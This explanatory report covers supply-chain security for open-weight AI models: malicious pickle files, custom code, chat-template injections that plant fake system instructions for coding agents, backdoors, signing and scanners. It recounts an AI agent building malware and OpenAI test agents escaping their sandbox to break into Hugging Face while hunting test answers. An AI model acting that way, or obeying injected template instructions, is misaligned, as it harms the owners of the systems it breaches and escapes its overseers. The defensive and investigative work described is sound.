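# Trusted builds and documentation for AI models shared through open repositories

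## What a model repository contains and what a trusted build is

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes it as files that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The main files contain the weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. People mostly get these files from a model hub, a website that hosts models for public download, such as Hugging Face (the largest), Kaggle or ModelScope. They often know little about a model beyond the uploader's account name and description. Trusted builds and documentation address that gap. A trusted build is, roughly, a release whose origin and contents an outsider can check. Documentation is the written record of what the model is for, how its developer trained it and where it fails.

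Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had counted 2,669,509 eight months earlier, so the hub gained a net total of more than 2,000 a day. Most models draw almost no attention. Wu and colleagues excluded models less than about six months old and repositories under 300 MiB, which often held no model files. Of the remaining 967,002, only 66,909 had two or more "likes" from users.

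Ownership of a hub bears on trust because whoever runs the hub is technically able to replace the files on it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, count a malicious hub or hub employee among the possible attackers. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, put the hub's users at more than 18 million and promised that it would stay open to models from every builder. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The sale had not closed by 4 December, but the companies still aimed to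 complete it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

### Inside a repository

Each model on the hub has its own repository. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes these repositories as version-controlled folders based on Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to their files.

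The weight files take up nearly all of the space. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, they total 54 gigabytes, which the developer usually splits across several files with names ending in .safetensors or, in older repositories, .bin. A configuration file, about a page of text, gives the number of layers, their width and similar dimensions, which loading software needs to arrange the weights into a working network. The tokenizer files hold the table that turns text into the numbers a model takes as input. A long word may become three pieces, each with its own number. The weights work properly only with the tokenizer the developer used in training.

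Models built for conversation also come with a chat template, a small script that formats each conversation before the model processes it. The template marks where the user's turn begins and ends, and it can add standing instructions that the user never sees. Some repositories also contain program code that runs on the downloader's machine. This code is typically included because the standard software libraries do not support the model's design.

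Finally, the README.md file is the model card, which describes the model's purpose, training, performance and limits. The hub displays it as the model's public page. A block at the top lists details such as the licence and training datasets in a form that programs can process. Many publishers omit the card. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found a README.md in 66.4% of 3,030,698 model repositories, but checked only that the file existed.

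Changing the tokenizer, the template or the code can alter what a model does, just as changing its weights can. If a check covers only the large weight files, an attacker could still tamper with the model through the other files.

### Versions that move and versions that stay

Every time a publisher uploads or edits a file, Git records a commit, which is a snapshot of the whole folder. Each commit has a hash, a 40-character string that Git computes from the contents and their history. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected 32.4 million commits from 2.96 million model repositories, an average of about eleven per repository.

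A branch is a name that points to one of these commits. The default branch is "main", and when the publisher adds a commit, "main" moves forward to it. The usual download tools fetch "main" unless the user specifies something else, so an application can receive different files from one day to the next with no change to its own code. Specifying a commit hash instead, which programmers call pinning, returns either exactly that version or an error message. A tag such as "v1.0" doesn't guarantee a fixed version, because the publisher can delete the tag and attach the same name to another commit.

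Mojica-Hanke and colleagues had this problem in their own study. They wanted to describe the hub as it was on 2 September 2026, but collecting the data took about three weeks, and they read each card as it was when they collected it. Some of their cards may contain edits from as late as 27 September.

A pinned file can still go offline. The researchers could retrieve no commits for 2.2% of the model repositories because the owners had deleted or closed those repositories since the first listing. And if someone had already altered the files at the pinned commit, the user keeps the altered version.

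### From the developer to the application

Several parties have often modified a model before someone runs it. Suppose a laboratory publishes the model with 27 billion weights. A company then fine-tunes it, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, such as legal contracts. The company can publish a complete new set of weights or only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that software applies to the original. Next, a hobbyist quantizes the company's model by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the weights from 54 gigabytes to around 14, small enough for a good home computer. The hobbyist packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into a single file in GGUF, a popular format for sharing quantized models. An application developer then writes the address of the hobbyist's repository into a program.

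People who use that program may see only the laboratory's name for the model, but the laboratory never handled the file on their machines. Any guarantee the laboratory gave for its own files no longer applied once someone altered them.

Hugging Face's listing from October 2026 shows that third-party versions of popular models are common and sometimes have more downloads than the originals. The developer's own repository for a model named flint had 14,000 downloads, against 178,000 for a GGUF version from Unsloth, an account that specialises in repackaging. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 117,000 downloads from its developer's repository and 1.38 million in a quantized version from another group, ISTA-DASLab. For Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the official repository had more downloads, with 7.52 million against 1.73 million for a modified and quantized variant by an account named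 DavidAU. The counts include automatic downloads by software, as Wu and colleagues point out, so they are only a loose measure of how many people use each version.

The hub held 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, according to an August 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. The same report ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives. A dataset on the hub, *hf derivatives monthly*, gives a somewhat lower total for Qwen of 134,553, made up of 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tuned models, 9,564 quantized models and some of other kinds. Quantized copies are only 7% of that total, but a single popular one can end up on more machines than the model it came from.

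### Digest, signature, provenance and attestation

Four basic tools recur in every scheme for checking such files.

A *digest* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With the common method SHA-256, the digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter gives an entirely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. A user who has the right digest can therefore confirm that every byte of a 54-gigabyte download is correct. But if the digest is posted on the same web page as the file, an intruder who can replace the file can also replace the digest.

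A *public-key signature* links a digest to whoever vouches for it. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. For example, a laboratory computes the digest of its weight file and signs it with the private key. A user downloads the file, computes the digest again and checks it against the signature with the public key. The check fails if a single byte differs or if the signer used another key. The user must still know that the public key belongs to the laboratory. A published standard for signing models extends the method to all the files of a release at once.

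*Provenance* is the record of where an artifact (any file or set of files in a release) came from. For the hobbyist's GGUF file, the record might include the date it was made (3 May), the commit in the company's repository it was made from, the conversion program and its version (2.1), and the precision (4 bits per weight). Nobody could repeat the work with confidence without the commit and the version number.

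An *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact. The hobbyist could put the provenance record and the digest of the finished file into one document and sign it. Readers would then know who made the statement and exactly which file it concerns, but not whether it is true. An attestation is more credible when the signer has no reason to lie, as with an independent service that ran the conversion itself.

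### Four questions about a release

The word "build" comes from software, where it means turning source code into a finished program. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare this process to training an AI model. Training code corresponds roughly to source code, training data to some of the components a program depends on, the training run to the build, and the trained model to the finished program. Fine-tuning and quantization are further builds, each with its own inputs and maker.

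A careful user can put four questions to any release:

- Who released this?
- Are the bytes unchanged?
- Was it made from the stated inputs?
- Is its description true?

A trusted build is a release that someone other than the publisher can check to confirm who published it, that its files are unchanged, and that it was built from the stated inputs. Establishing whether the release is described accurately requires documentation and people who test its claims.

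A model's publisher may not be who it appears to be. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports of attackers on Hugging Face who chose names that made their models seem to come from well-known organisations. Even if a laboratory did release the model from the account the user found, the file may have changed since. In 2023 a researcher found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, the strings of characters that let software act for an account. Anyone with the right token could have put a different file under the owner's name.

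Checking that a file is unchanged does not show how it was produced. In October 2024 the press reported that ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model. If the company had published a model from such a run, the digest would have matched and the signature would have been valid. Both checks would also pass if someone quantizing a model accidentally converted last month's version and signed the result, even though users would receive the wrong model.

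An outsider can confirm the inputs by repeating the build and comparing the results, although outsiders cannot rebuild some quantized files. Even if a rebuild confirms that the company's legal model comes from the stated data and code, the model card may still report a score of 90% on a test where the model scores 70%. Publishers write their own cards, and Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that nothing prevents them from lying.

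A model may still be unsafe even if the answer to all four questions is "yes". The stated training data may contain material that an attacker planted on a public website, and that the developer collected in good faith and listed correctly. The model may then carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a trigger the attacker chose. This can happen even though the developer is known, the files are intact, the inputs are as stated and the card is accurate as far as anyone can tell. A model can also be openly dangerous. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a similar limit in Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. A log entry doesn't guarantee that a certificate is good, but it gives the website's owner a chance to notice a bad one.

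### Tampering and misuse

Tampering is an unauthorised or concealed change to a model that harms the people who use it, such as when an intruder swaps a weight file or a repackager hides an instruction in the chat template. Misuse is the use of a model by its own user to harm others, for example by writing fraudulent messages. Users want the checks to work against tampering because they are its victims, but a user who misuses a model already knows what it is.

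The same change to a model can be made deceptively or openly. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, notes that hostile actors can fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards and then distribute the result freely. If they present it as the original, a signature check against the developer's key would expose the deception. Often there is no deception. The hub's October listing included a version of the image model Qwen-Image 2.1 with "Uncensored" in its name and 2.18 million downloads. The download count does not show how people used it, but those who chose it because of that label got what they wanted, and a valid signature would only have assured them that the file was genuine.

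The developer has little control over either kind of copy. A hub can take a repository down, but as the NTIA points out, people who already have the weights can share them by other means. A signature on the original doesn't stop someone from altering a private copy, and it stays valid if they do. Evidence that signing reduces tampering would therefore not show that it reduces misuse.

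## How repository models are tampered with, and what safe file formats and scanners stop

Attackers have tampered with almost every part of a model repository. They hide programs in weight files, add harmful Python code, rewrite chat templates and alter the weights themselves. They often borrow a familiar name so that people will download the result. Harmful code in a weight file or a Python file runs as soon as someone loads the model and can steal passwords or take over the computer. Rewritten templates and altered weights usually do their damage later, through the text the model reads or produces. Developers designed safe file formats and scanners mainly to stop harmful code at loading, and both do much less against the other methods.

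### Weight files that run code

For years most developers shared weights in files made with pickle, Python's built-in tool for saving objects to disk. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, still saves in this format by default. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, and an instruction can call almost any function installed on the computer. A legitimate file calls the routine that arranges numbers into a matrix, but an attacker can insert a call to a function that runs system commands. Python then runs those commands while it loads the file, before the user has started using the model.

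Security researchers have known of such files on Hugging Face for years. The software security company JFrog analysed one in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024). *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that researchers found on 30 March 2026. It was presented as Qwen2, an older language model from Alibaba, but held no weights, only a pickle file that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, while even the smallest real Qwen2 takes up about a gigabyte. The fake had been online for three days and had 108 downloads.

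### Custom code and configuration files

Some repositories openly include Python files for unusual model designs, and an entry in the configuration file points to them. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is supposed to run these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Their code can then do anything the user's account can do, such as reading saved passwords or sending data over the internet.

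Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, examined this practice on five model-sharing platforms and found that many projects rely on unsafe default settings. They also read more than 600 online discussions among developers, many of whom were confused about what a stranger's code can do when it runs.

A campaign that began in September 2026 depended on that setting. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted users of the model-serving programs Xinference and GPUStack. The attacker wanted servers with graphics processors, which can mine cryptocurrency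 as well as run models. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a mining program, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever someone stopped it and removed any rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

That one repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warned against reading the downloads as a count of infected servers. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000 in Pearl, a cryptocurrency. The researchers watched nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had noticed.

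Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the linked accounts after complaints about the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version included a script that could break out of a container, the software enclosure meant to isolate a program from the rest of a server. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy was still available from another account.

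On 24 November 2026, JFrog's *The Agent That Robbed Itself* described a campaign that an AI agent appears to have built and run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts the report in detail. A new account uploaded "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", a fake version of a small Meta model. The fake model's code collected passwords and access keys from any machine that loaded it, then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, a site that a victim's server already had reason to contact.

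Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made the upload and published that machine's secrets. These secrets revealed an offensive hacking agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, along with its access key and a database password. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a redesigned fake called "mistral-7b-utterance". Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day. Only two were finished traps; nine were malformed tests, and the other two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen anything from a real victim.

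### Chat templates

Developers write chat templates in Jinja, a language for filling in text, and well-designed software runs them in a restricted environment that keeps them from reaching the rest of the computer. Some servers skip this restriction, and the first fake in the JFrog case included a template that tried to exploit those servers. Even a template that stays inside the restricted environment can cause harm by adding instructions that the user doesn't see.

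On 26 November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a project called malspark. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious GGUF repositories with a total of 2,428 downloads. The title overstates the finding, since downloads are only a loose guide to the number of people affected. The scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), so about one in 45,000 of them was malicious.

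An account named Mir2k had uploaded two of the five, on 22 and 24 November. A GGUF file lists where each block of weights begins and ends, and the software that runs the model reads only those parts. Mir2k had added a Windows program of about 11 megabytes after the last block. It was a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. At first it did nothing, and the models worked normally. On 26 November, Mir2k changed both chat templates so that each model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

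ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that these two models were downloaded 1,488 and 458 times, and that anyone who downloaded them before 26 November has the trojan on disk without the template that activates it. Pinning an earlier commit would also have kept out the new template, but not the trojan, which was already in the file.

The other three repositories, with 482 downloads, came from an account named timdedid and targeted people who use AI agents to write software. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script, which an agent with permission to run commands might follow.

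All five models were advertised as uncensored, a category in high demand. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the hub in July with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the malicious files was still available that day from Ollama, a tool and catalogue for running models at home, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file without downloading it, by matching the SHA-256 digest listed on Ollama to the one Düzgün had published.

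Researchers had already shown parts of this attack in the laboratory. According to Düzgün, Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues tested them in 2026 on 18 models and four programs for running models. Düzgün found no earlier public report of a real attack that combined a program hidden after the weights with a template activated days later.

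### Altered weights

An attacker can tamper with a model by changing its weights, without adding any code. The best-known demonstration is *PoisonGPT*, published by the French company Mithril Security in July 2023. Its researchers used a technique for editing single facts to make GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to walk on the Moon. The model otherwise behaved much as before, and its accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers uploaded it under the account name "EleuterAI", leaving out the "h" in EleutherAI.

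A backdoor is harder to find than a false fact planted in a model. Asking the right question exposes the false fact, but a tester has no reason to guess the attacker's trigger. Some altered weights pass tests at full precision and misbehave only after an honest third party quantizes them.

None of the malicious uploads of 2026 described above depended on secretly altered weights. Such attacks may be rare, because stealing passwords with a short script is much easier than planting a backdoor and benefits the attacker immediately. But the investigators may also have missed some, because they were looking for programs and instructions. These can be recognised in a file, whereas a changed weight is one number among billions.

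### False and abandoned names

"EleuterAI" is an example of typosquatting, the use of a name that people will mistake for a familiar one. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation under the account "Open-OSS" (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a Python file that downloaded a program for stealing passwords from Windows computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the page had instructions to download the repository and run a script, so the attack didn't depend on a fault in the software that loads models.

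The repository was among the most popular on the hub at the time, with more than 200,000 downloads. In an earlier version of the report, HiddenLayer called that figure "likely artificially inflated". If so, the attacker inflated a number that many people use to judge whether a model is safe. Hugging Face has since disabled the repository.

An attacker can also register an account name that software already refers to. Programmers often keep their own models in a folder called "checkpoints" and load them by folder and file name. Hugging Face account and repository names are written the same way, so if the folder is missing, the loading software may look for an account called "checkpoints" on Hugging Face instead. Checkmarx, a security company, found that nobody had registered that account name, so it registered that name and several similar ones to keep them from attackers.

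Deleted accounts carry a similar risk. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a developer deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could register the name and recreate its repositories. Programs that still used the old address would then download the new owner's files. Unit 42 demonstrated the problem on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which offered models from Hugging Face in their own catalogues. Pinning a commit helps because the new repository doesn't contain the old commit, so the download fails.

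### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

An attacker who controlled the hub itself could replace files in genuine repositories without using a false name. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke far enough into Hugging Face's systems to raise that possibility.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got online through an internal service for installing software. Some that could not solve their tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they became "hyperfocused". The model mainly responsible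 was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

On 10 July an agent gathered 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed on the internet, all of which allowed it to read and change files. The next day agents attacked the servers that process datasets for display on the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in that process to run code. By 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers and had collected more passwords and keys. They also obtained a limited amount of private data.

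Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI's security team traced it to the company's own evaluation, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that run on the hub) and verified that its own published software was clean. To reconstruct the attack, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. Hugging Face's later post, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the intruders' route and the investigation in more technical detail. But the July disclosure gives no method for checking the public models. A search of the log would show tampering only if the log was complete, and a file uploaded with a stolen credential can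 look like an ordinary update by the owner. Comparing the hub's files with digests stored elsewhere would be a more independent test.

OpenAI's account gives a plausible reason for the good outcome. The agents were trying to get the answers to their test, and altering other people's models would not have helped. Intruders with the same access who wanted to spread a backdoor would have had a reason to alter those models.

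### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face introduced the safetensors format in 2022 to replace pickle. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header that follows. The header lists every tensor (a block of numbers, such as a matrix) with its name, its number format, its dimensions and the positions where its data begin and end. The rest of the file contains the numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns at two bytes per number must take 33,554,432 bytes, and the loading software can check this before it uses the data.

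The safetensors format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader only copies numbers into memory, and it treats a program placed among them as more numbers. As Düzgün points out, the loader also rejects any file whose listed tensors don't fill all the space after the header, so Mir2k could not have attached a trojan to the end of a safetensors file as it did with GGUF. In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library, and the auditors found no serious flaw that would let a file run code.

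Many publishers have switched, but *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. People who need those models can limit what a pickle file can do. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default allowed only a short list of functions needed to rebuild weights. According to ThreatRoundup, this default blocks the pickle files in the November campaign. However, *PickleBall* found that 15% of the pickle models could not load under such a policy. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers also disclosed a flaw in earlier versions that let a file run code even with the restriction on.

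Safetensors protects only the weight file. A repository with safetensors weights can still include a harmful Python file, a rewritten chat template or a configuration file that points to an attacker's code. The most popular fake Qwen2 had no weights at all. PoisonGPT's false fact would remain after conversion to safetensors, because the format stores whatever numbers the publisher supplies.

The software that reads the other files can also have faults. On 4 June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a serious one in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372. An attacker could put a harmful entry in a model's configuration file, and the library would run the attacker's code during an ordinary load. This happened even with trust_remote_code switched off, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model load* (2026) explains, so users who had followed Hugging Face's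 own safety advice were exposed. The fault affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x (Tarre, 2026, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*).

The July intrusion exposed a different weakness in software that reads data. OpenAI's agents exploited the way Hugging Face handled HDF5, a format for storing large tables of numbers, along with a fault in how it handled templates. An HDF5 file can refer to data in another file on the same computer, and the agents used this feature to make Hugging Face's servers read out their own secret keys. Safetensors has no equivalent feature, since the positions listed in its header all refer to places inside the file itself.

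### How scanners work and how much they catch

Hugging Face scans the files people upload and displays the results beside them. An antivirus program compares each file with known malware. For pickle files, a tool also lists the functions each file would call, without running it, and marks those that look dangerous. Outside companies, including JFrog and Protect AI, add their own scans, and The Next Web (2026) also mentions a partnership with the security company Wiz. Flagged files usually stay available, and some flagged models continue to attract users.

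The scanners missed several of the attacks described above. When researchers found the malicious pickle file in March 2026, every scanner on the hub had either reported no issue or not yet finished. Protect AI's and JFrog's tools did not flag the fake Qwen2 in October. Antipov explains that the tools looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, while the harm came from what an ordinary Python script did. The fake "mistral-7b-utterance" in November also drew no warning. It contained no pickle file, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine.

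Attackers can also design a pickle file to get past a scanner. The Next Web describes a technique called nullifAI, in which attackers packed files in an unusual way that PickleScan, the hub's pickle scanner, could not handle properly, but PyTorch could still run the harmful code. A scanner has to interpret a file exactly as the loading software does, because attackers can exploit any difference between them.

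In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identified 22 ways in which five common AI libraries load pickle files. Existing scanners entirely missed 19 of them. The researchers also collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse but that are missing from the usual lists of dangerous functions. Almost all of these got past most scanners, and 89% got past the best one. Experts built these attacks to avoid detection, so the results don't show what share of all malicious uploads scanners miss. They do indicate that a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe if the attacker is skilled.

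PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, blocks every function a model shouldn't need, rather than only those on a list of dangerous ones. It works out which functions a harmless pickle file would need by examining the source code of the library that made the model. In their tests it rejected every malicious model, while the scanners they compared it with missed some. It also rejected 20.2% of the harmless models. A company might accept that rate for a server that handles customers' data, but on a model hub it would anger many publishers.

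False alarms are a problem even at much lower rates because malicious models are so rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the hub's 3.27 million models are malicious, and that a scanner catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce 950 correct warnings and about 32,700 false ones, so only about 3% of its warnings would be right.

*4M Models Scanned* (Protect AI and Hugging Face, 2025) reports that by April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Most of those findings can't have been deliberate attacks if other counts are even roughly right. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found 91 malicious models among about 705,000. JFrog said in March 2025 that its scanner removed more than 96% of the false alarms from existing tools on the hub and found 25 malicious models that they had missed. That comparison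 needs some caution because JFrog sells scanning software. Its scanner was also one of those that failed to flag the fake Qwen2 the following year.

Scanning the weights themselves is at an earlier stage. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger. Models tend to memorise the examples an attacker trained them on, so the scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments cause a sudden change in its behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish how many false alarms it would raise across a hub of millions. The method also works best when the backdoor always gives the same output, and an attacker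 who knows this can choose a backdoor whose output varies.

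## Signing a model and checking the signature

A signature lets a user check that the files on their computer are exactly the ones a particular publisher approved. This is a narrower check than a scanner's, which searches a file for signs of harm. The main standard for signing AI models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes the format, which engineers at Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and other companies developed. A free program called model-signing creates and checks the signatures. Its first stable version came out in April 2025.

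### From files to a signature

The program first computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, usually with SHA-256. This includes the weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and any Python code. By default, the program leaves out only Git's record-keeping files.

Next it writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's name with its digest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) warns that if a publisher signed every file separately instead, someone could mix correctly signed files from different releases. An old tokenizer combined with new weights would pass every check, but the model would not work properly. If the publisher packed everything into one large file and signed that, a user who needed only one part would have to download and check it all.

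A single signature on the manifest covers the exact set of files, and the separate digest for each file still lets users check only the files they load. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), mentions repositories that offer the same model in both safetensors and pickle, although a user needs only one.

The program then places the manifest in a statement with a standard layout called in-toto and signs the statement with a private key. It saves the statement and signature in a small file, normally named model.sig, along with what a verifier will need, such as a public key or a certificate. The publisher uploads this file beside the model. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so the method works with any weight format. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program's manual, mentions a plan to add model card information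 to the signed statement.

### Checking the files

The check has four steps:

1. The user decides whose signature to accept for this model and gives the program that identity or public key.
2. The program confirms that the signature matches the statement and comes from that signer.
3. It computes the digest of each file on the user's disk.
4. It compares those digests with the manifest and accepts the model only if they all match.

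IBM tells users of its Granite models to expect the signer's identity to be Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's own login service. The company still describes model signing as experimental.

Suppose a model has four weight files, each containing a single letter (one byte) so that anyone can reproduce the digests. The publisher signs the files, and an attacker then changes the third file's letter from "c" to "e". The table gives the first eight characters of each SHA-256 digest.

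| File | Signed contents | Digest in manifest | Downloaded contents | Digest of download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1 | a | ca978112 | a | ca978112 |
| weights-2 | b | 3e23e816 | b | 3e23e816 |
| weights-3 | c | 2e7d2c03 | e | 3f79bb7b |
| weights-4 | d | 18ac3e73 | d | 18ac3e73 |

Step 2 succeeds because the attacker has not touched the manifest or the signature. Step 4 fails at weights-3. The attacker could write 3f79bb7b into the manifest so that all four files match, but step 2 would then fail because the publisher signed a different manifest. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be mathematically correct, and the check would fail only because the user asked for the publisher's identity and the signature came from someone else.

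In a similar test on a real model, Red Hat engineers signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 2B, deleted the configuration file and ran the check again. The program reported "Signature mismatch", which was a little misleading because the signature was intact and the missing file caused the failure. Later versions of the program give more detail.

By default, the check also fails if the folder contains a file that the manifest doesn't list. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore such files, which is convenient for people who keep notes or extra formats in the same folder. With the option on, however, the program would not warn them about a Python file that an attacker had added.

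The checking software can also have bugs. According to Sigstore's *Releases* page, when a check failed, the command-line tool in version 1.0 also printed that verification had passed and reported success to any program that had called it. An automated system relying on that report would have loaded an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It advises users to check the signature right after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. OpenSSF also recommends a check whenever someone uses one model to make another, as the company and the hobbyist in the earlier example would when they fine-tune and quantize.

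### Three ways to hold a key

OMS leaves the choice of keys to the publisher. The simplest option is a long-lived key pair, where the publisher keeps the private key for years and shares the public key, perhaps on its website. If the private key leaks, the thief can sign any file as the publisher until users learn to reject the key. Publishers can reduce that risk by storing the key in a hardware device, which the program has supported since version 1.1.0.

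In a certificate chain, a certificate authority signs a document stating that a public key belongs to, say, a laboratory, and a higher authority may vouch for that authority. The user needs to trust only the authority at the top, which suits a company that already runs such a system for its own software. The laboratory must still protect its private key.

By default, the program uses Sigstore, an open-source project that removes the need to keep a key. In the procedure Meiklejohn and colleagues describe, the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and the login service issues a token confirming the publisher's identity. The publisher's computer creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate that ties the key to the account and typically expires after 10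 minutes. The computer signs the model and sends a record of the signature to a public log, after which it no longer needs the private key.

An automated training system can sign a model the same way under its own identity, with no person logging in. The signature remains usable after the certificate expires because the log entry includes a time. A user can confirm years later that the publisher signed within the 10 minutes when the certificate was valid.

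### The public log

The operator of Rekor, Sigstore's append-only log, can add entries but is not supposed to change or remove old ones. Rekor stores the entries in a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one digest remains for the whole log. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring digest at each level, and anyone can recompute the final digest from the entry and those digests. A proof for a log of about a million entries needs 20 digests. The signature file includes this proof, so a user can check it offline.

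A log protects against an attack that checking the signature alone would not detect. Suppose a rogue employee who can sign for a laboratory makes a backdoored second version of a model and gets it to one customer. The customer's check succeeds, and without a log, nobody else would know that the second version exists. If the customer's software requires a log entry, the employee must record the signature in public, where colleagues can find it. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default partly because it protects against such "split-view" attacks.

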